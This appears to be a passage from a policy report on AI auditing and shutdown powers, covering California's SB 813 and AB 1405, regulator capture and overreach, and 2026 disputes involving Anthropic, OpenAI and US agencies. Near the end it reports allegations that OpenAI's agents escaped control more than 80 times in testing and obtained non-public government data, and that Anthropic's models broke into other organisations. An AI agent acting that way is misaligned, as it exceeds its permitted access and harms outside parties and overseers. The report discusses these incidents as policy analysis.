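Newsom signed two laws on outside checks in September 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates the state's independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors more broadly.

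SB 813 began as a much riskier proposal than the final law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version in which the Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm the models caused. A certificate would have been extremely valuable, and certifiers could have attracted business by being lenient. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

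By the summer of 2026, McNerney wanted a seven-member commission to set standards for audits and for choosing the verification organisations. One seat would have been reserved for a larger AI business and another for a smaller one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have all the necessary expertise. The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency and gives companies no votes, but the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as safety experts, to help draft the criteria.

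The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verification organisation accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This bars a company from paying directly for a favourable result, but a verifier still has an incentive to give the result its client prefers in order to win next year's contract.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organisation, and it gives these organisations no right to see anything. The organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they do not have to report what they find about the models.

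From 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered auditors from checking whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with California's AI laws. To register, an auditor has to pay a fee and describe its methods, but doesn't have to pass an examination. The independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bar auditors from checking their own work and from negotiating for a job with the client during an audit. An auditing firm also can't assign someone to an audit if they worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

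Earlier versions of AB 1405 would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them start the next day. American law on company accounts is stricter. Since 2002 it has barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

The auditor gives its report to the client and must list any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Neither the auditor nor the client has to send the report to the state. The auditor's employees can report misconduct to state officials, but neither law protects a developer's employee who speaks to an evaluator.

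Newsom's September order also sped up work on the auditor register. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that the agency must now finish the main part by December 2027. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws laid the groundwork for audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Who wanted the two laws?

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network and several AI safety groups supported it. The technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill because other states were writing different standards. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless McNerney amended it. The Assembly committee's July list of supporters and opponents included no frontier developers.

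AB 1405 divided people in a similar way. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the bill in *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025). The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups argued that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked common standards. They had a point, but a register and professional rules can help build such an industry.

Auditors had their own interests. Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, reports that BABL AI, an auditing company, strongly supported AB 1405. Registration could make customers trust auditors more, but it could also keep new auditors out. Accountants got the best terms, because licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards don't have to comply separately with the bill's independence rules. This pattern is consistent with Stigler's theory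 of regulation, which he tested using occupational licensing.

The fee could also be a barrier. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small team of specialists might not. The fee may be lower, though, because the state may charge less than its full costs.

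Other laws and proposals give outside checkers more power than California's do:

| | Must developers hire a checker? | Who chooses and pays? | What can the checker see? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | All materials reasonably needed | State officials can read the report, and the public gets a summary |
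| Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Unredacted materials, staff and records | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Yes, regularly | The developer, possibly with pooled or public funding | Unredacted risk reports and the most capable models | The public, in a published review |

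The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Both were therefore willing to accept mandatory audits, at least when they could choose the auditor.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

The November report suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers. This proposal has the best evidence behind it, since random assignment was part of the system that worked in Gujarat. It would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. But there are few evaluators, and one that is good at testing for cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons. The state would probably have to choose at random among those qualified for each test, and sometimes only one might qualify.

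Pooled funding would stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator's income. It works best if each developer's contribution is fixed by law, because a voluntary pool would still depend on the biggest donors. Anthropic therefore made a serious concession when it proposed a state-managed fund in its October letter to Newsom. The November report also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but that money would go to a public computing service called CalCompute. A surcharge would make thorough audits more expensive and give developers another reason to prefer cheap ones.

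Assigning evaluators or pooling their funding does not give them access to the model. A developer could accept an evaluator it did not choose, then answer the evaluator's questions slowly and incompletely. The law would also have to specify what evaluators can see and how quickly, as the Illinois and federal proposals partly do.

Evaluators could also send their findings to the regulator before the developer can edit them. This would make it much harder for the developer to hide bad findings. Employees might also be more guarded, because anything they told an evaluator could be used in a lawsuit. The regulator would need staff who could understand the findings, or it would have to ask the developer to explain them.

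The November report recommended letting the state revoke the licences of evaluators that lack independence or expertise. Evaluators would then have more to fear than losing a client, but the threat is only believable if someone else can do the work. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, only four large firms remained to audit the world's biggest companies. Frontier AI has even fewer experienced evaluators, so a state might tolerate a mediocre one for fear of having none.

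Reserved seats can bring in people an agency might otherwise ignore, such as workers or safety researchers, but they can also guarantee the industry a place. Encode, one of SB 1047's co-sponsors, wanted the legislature to appoint some of SB 813's commissioners so that no single branch of government controlled them, and McNerney agreed. Splitting the appointments protects against a governor who is close to the industry, but it works less well if the industry also has allies in the legislature.

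### How exposed was SB 1047's board?

The Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, with one seat for the AI industry. That member could have decided a vote only when the other eight were evenly split. The member might have had more influence through expertise, because they could have been the only one on the board who knew how a company planned its training runs.

Developers could have gained most by persuading the Board to raise the computing threshold, which would have exempted some models from the law. Few voters would have followed such a technical question, so Culpepper's theory suggests that developers would have had a good chance of succeeding. It would have been much harder for them to use the Board to burden small competitors, because only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold that exempted those competitors. The Board was therefore more vulnerable to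 corrosive capture than to entry-barrier capture.

The auditors were probably easier to capture than the Board. Developers would have hired them directly, much as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The Board could have approved stricter rules on auditor independence, but it is unclear whether those rules could have let the state assign or pay auditors. The June draft would have given developers an even stronger reason to want a friendly auditor, because it made release depend on the audit.

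Capturing the Board would not have protected a developer from the Attorney General or the courts. But both would have relied partly on the audit reports, so a lenient auditor could have weakened the case against the developer before it reached court.

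## Do regulators overreach under political pressure?

Regulators face pressure from voters and politicians as well as from companies. Voters and politicians usually apply it after something has gone wrong, and they may push an official into overreach, which means restricting a product more than its risk justifies or using a power for something other than its legal purpose.

### Unequal blame

Suppose an official must decide whether to halt a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A halt would prevent the harm, but a needless halt would cost $50 million. A halt has a 99 percent chance of being needless, so its expected cost is $49.5 million. Society does better if the official permits the model, because the expected harm is only $10 million.

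But the official may care more about blame. Suppose permitting a harmful model brings 1,000 units of blame, a needless halt brings 5, and a correct decision brings none. If the model has a 1% chance of being harmful, the expected blame is 10 for permitting it and 4.95 for halting it, so the official halts it.

Now raise the possible harm to $10 billion, and suppose the industry complains loudly enough to raise the blame for a needless halt to 20. The blame for permitting harm stays at 1,000, perhaps because an official can lose their job only once. Halting is now right for society, but the official permits the model:

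| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society from permitting | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss to society from halting | $49.5 million | $49.5 million |
| Better choice for society | Permit | Halt |
| Expected blame for permitting | 10 | 10 |
| Expected blame for halting | 4.95 | 19.8 |
| What the official does | Halts | Permits |

The official halts models at the wrong level of risk when the ratio of blame for harm to blame for a needless halt differs from the ratio of the losses themselves. In the first case, harm causes 20 times the loss of a needless halt but brings 200 times the blame. The official therefore halts any model with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of causing harm, although halting is worthwhile only above about 4.8 percent. In the second case, the official waits until the chance reaches about 2 percent, although halting is worthwhile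 from about 0.5 percent.

The same official, with the same motives, can be too strict or too lenient. Needless halts tend to attract little blame because nobody finds out what the model would have done. A large developer can counter this by complaining to journalists and legislators. A small or unpopular developer may not be able to, so it has more reason to fear overreach.

### Drug approval after 1962

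The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long faced political pressure to be cautious about approving drugs. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

Congress had tightened the rules in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve it, whereas previously they could start selling if the agency did not object in time.

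Sam Peltzman, the Chicago economist who later revised Stigler's theory, tried to measure the cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for most of the shortfall. He found little sign that it had kept many useless drugs off the market. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

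Peltzman's estimate is probably too high. He inferred the value of drugs from their sales, which are a poor guide when doctors choose the drugs and patients cannot easily judge them. The number of new drugs had also started falling before 1962. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity fell in both countries during the 1960s, but about twice as steeply in the United States. Some of the American decline would therefore have happened without the 1962 law, but the law probably caused part of it.

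Daniel Carpenter, who helped define regulatory capture, argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that comparing the years before and after 1962 doesn't cleanly measure the law's effect, because FDA officials had begun asking in the 1950s for evidence that drugs worked. He also thought the agency was protecting its reputation, not simply avoiding blame. An approval is hard to reverse without admitting a mistake, so officials have a reason to wait for more evidence. But a reputation for care also benefits the public, because doctors and patients can trust the drugs the agency approves.

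The FDA later came under pressure to approve drugs faster. AIDS activists protested at its headquarters in 1988 to demand quicker access to treatments, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. In the model's terms, the agency now faced more blame for needless delay. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. If they were right, the FDA approved some drugs too quickly despite its reputation for excessive caution.

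### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the country. A presidential commission concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been complacent about safety. The regulator then stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans. Utilities had to alter dozens of half-built plants.

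Critics of nuclear regulation treat this as a clear case of overreach because many plants finished in the 1980s cost several times their original budgets. The new rules almost certainly explain some of the increase, since changing a plant during construction is expensive and interest accumulates while the plant stands idle.

Reactor costs were rising fast before the Three Mile Island accident. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, estimated in 1981 that the real cost of building a reactor had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. He attributed much of the increase to stricter safety rules, but those rules came before the accident, so panic over it cannot explain them. Utilities had also started cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive.

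Poor management is another explanation. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for most of the increase in US nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may still have contributed to those indirect costs, because a new rule can force engineers to redo their work. Costs also rose in France, though less, despite a state-owned utility building standardised plants with strong government support. In South Korea, costs fell. Regulation is therefore only one of several causes, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

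The rules may have prevented another accident, so even a good estimate of their cost would not show whether they were excessive. The commission's findings suggest that the regulator was too lenient before Three Mile Island, so some tightening was justified.

### Could other interests turn an AI regulator against AI?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people worry too much about AI companies capturing a central regulator and too little about other groups doing so. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813. He thought technology companies had rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. But AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and media companies, who are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics.

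If one agency had general power over frontier AI, these groups could all lobby it to slow AI down or make it less useful. Ball called this a "legal chokepoint". For example, they might ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. This would be capture by a special interest, even though it would look like strict regulation of AI companies.

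Ball also feared that politicians would use the agency to avoid hard decisions. He thought legislatures should openly decide whether to protect lawyers' incomes or give people cheaper legal help, instead of leaving that political question to an agency meant to deal with technical risks. A politician with influence over the agency could also use it to punish a company they disliked. Ball noted that companies would share sensitive information only if they trusted that an aggressive regulator would not use it against them.

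He proposed letting several private bodies compete to regulate developers, with the government authorising and supervising them. A developer that joined voluntarily would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. An early version of SB 813 took a similar approach.

One reply is that a regulator's powers can be narrower. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models could have approved computing thresholds and audit rules, but it would have had no power to protect lawyers from competition with chatbots. Ball's argument is much stronger against an agency that could impose any condition on any AI product.

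Threatened professions can also lobby legislatures directly, without a central regulator. Ball's own example of a rule requiring professional review came from a bill in the Nevada Senate. He acknowledged that the problem could arise under any kind of regulation, but thought it was worse with a single regulator. That seems right if winning over one agency is easier than winning over many legislators, but those professionals also vote in legislators' elections.

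Ball's remedy risks favoring developers instead. Private regulators that compete for developers' business may protect developers from lawyers and doctors, but these regulators depend on developers for money, as AI auditors do. Ball included safeguards against a race to the bottom, but competition would still reward a regulator for being easy to work with.

Politicians can also interfere when there is no AI regulator. In 2026 the US government had no general AI safety agency with the power to stop a model, so officials who wanted to act against a developer used procurement and export laws.

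### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. The company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of the models, and negotiations broke down.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth formally found that the company's Claude models posed a significant supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

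Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic under a law that defines supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

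In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 law that covers risks from "any person". The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, and that the law did not require bad intent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system would fail when needed. They rejected the retaliation claim because they believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

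Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building restrictions into its product. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

The Pentagon did not have to buy a model that might refuse its orders. The claim of overreach is stronger for the ban on contractors using Claude, since they might have used it for defence work unrelated to weapons or surveillance. Hegseth had to find that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, but ending the contract seems to have been one.

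The government was punishing a developer for having restrictions, so fear of an AI disaster does not explain this dispute. The dispute is still a reason to worry about shutdown powers, because an official who can turn off a company's main product could threaten to do so unless the company removed a safeguard the official disliked.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why?

In June 2026 Anthropic shut down its two most advanced models after an order from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order on 12 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export.

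Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and said it was complying.

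The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop almost all new model releases.

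*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the company that had reported the jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it was probably not trying to hurt a competitor. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an administration official told Axios that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined. Semafor adds that officials were also worried about Mythos reaching a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

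Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government made its own assessments of frontier models, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for them. The letter did not need approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, as a licence might have, and there was no interagency review.

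The department began to ease the controls after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos, and on 30 June he lifted the controls. Gold reports that Anthropic had worked with officials to address risks that neither side disclosed.

Nobody outside the talks can say whether the danger justified the order. The quick reversal might mean that Anthropic had fixed a serious problem, or that there had never been one. The blame model could explain both the order and the reversal. After a warning from Amazon, officials would have looked negligent if an attack had followed, but pressure to restore the models grew as customers and allied governments complained. The order could also have come from a grudge, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes some people suspected because of the Pentagon dispute.

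There is better evidence that Lutnick stretched his legal powers. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Claude a question never receives the model, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

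The department could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

Kessler's bureau has been less active elsewhere. As of July, it had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. In 2025, Ball cited the bureau as his example of an agency that Congress had left too underfunded and ill-equipped to do its job. An agency can therefore overreach against one company while neglecting much of its ordinary work.

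### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California acted more slowly against OpenAI, and through a court. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. He also alleged that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a whole community.

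The complaint includes OpenAI's report that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some agents allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, but not all of the incidents were attacks on outsiders. Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure testing environments, make OpenAI give up any profits from misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty would total about $200,000, so the other measures would matter far more to OpenAI.

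OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer had found. This objection is partly fair, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The attack on Hugging Face was also unusually large, and prosecutors often start with the clearest case.

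Bonta is an elected official and the attack had alarmed the public, so he had a political reason to sue. However, he filed the case 13 days after the November elections, too late to win anyone votes in them. He was also responding to an attack that had already happened, whereas Lutnick was trying to prevent a possible one.

Public nuisance is flexible enough that a court could stretch it to cover ordinary research. But OpenAI can contest the claim before it has to change anything, so the claim is a much weaker example of overreach than the order against Anthropic. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

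### Europe's delays

European officials have more power over AI developers than American officials do, but they have used it cautiously. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the system, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

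The delay did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August. It had announced no fines by the end of November. Four months without a fine does not prove that the Commission is lenient, because large investigations usually take longer. But if political pressure always pushed regulators to overreach, the attack on Hugging Face should have made the Commission eager to use this power.

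Many European voters and companies worry that Europe is falling behind in AI, so politicians there face more blame for restricting it. The delay may still be sensible, since companies were waiting for the technical standards they needed in order to comply.

### What limits should a shutdown power have?

Under California's proposal, state officials would decide whether a developer had failed to contain a dangerous system. Court review, a duty to use the least restrictive measure, an expiry date, and thresholds fixed by statute could restrain those officials.

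Court review is the most familiar limit on overreach, and SB 1047 relied on it. It works poorly for short emergencies if the judge rules only afterwards. Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling against the Pentagon, while the suspension of Fable lasted 18 days. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand, as Anthropic proposed, would solve that problem but slow an emergency halt. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, so review may add delay without correcting many mistakes.

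A duty to choose the least restrictive measure would suit AI, because officials could often do something narrower than shutting down a whole model. But Hegseth had a similar duty when he excluded Anthropic, and the appeals court accepted his finding that no milder measure would be enough. Such a duty does little to restrain officials if they can meet it with a bare assertion. The test should also cover an order's practical effects, since Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners but cut off Americans too.

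An expiry date can make a halt worthwhile when a longer one would not be. Suppose the $50 million in the model is the cost of a needless 30-day halt, and investigators need three days to learn whether the danger is real. A needless three-day halt then costs $5 million. Its expected cost is $4.95 million, less than the $10 million of expected harm, so society gains from a short halt even in the first case.

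Expiry also makes it easier for an official to back down. Lifting an order requires someone to sign a document saying that the model is safe, and that person will take the blame if it isn't. Letting an order lapse requires no such signature. An official might renew the order automatically, so a judge should have to approve any extension. For an emergency, this seems better than requiring a judge's approval at the start, because the state could stop the model immediately but would soon have to show its evidence.

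Statutory thresholds limit what an official can treat as an emergency. CalMatters reports that California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. An official would still have to predict whether a particular jailbreak could do that much harm. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would allow shutdown orders after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This would avoid some of the guesswork, but the order would come too late to prevent that incident.

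The wording of a statute can matter a great deal. Anthropic won under a law that required an adversary but lost, for the same conduct, under one that covered any person. Different courts decided the cases, which may also help explain the results. A legislature that wants a shutdown power only for escaped models or mass-casualty attacks should put that limit in the statute, because officials may use any broader wording.

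These limits make halting harder, so they help only if officials would otherwise halt too often. In the second case of the model, where industry pressure has made the official too lenient, they would make the problem worse. A legislature could reduce this risk by also requiring officials to explain publicly why they did not act on an evaluator's warning. Officials would then face more blame for permitting a dangerous AI model, but needless halts would be no easier.

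Limits on formal orders also don't prevent informal pressure. In June the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI had no formal order to appeal, and it complied but said this should not become the long-term default. An executive order that month set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When a member of Congress asked what would happen if the next developer refused to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.
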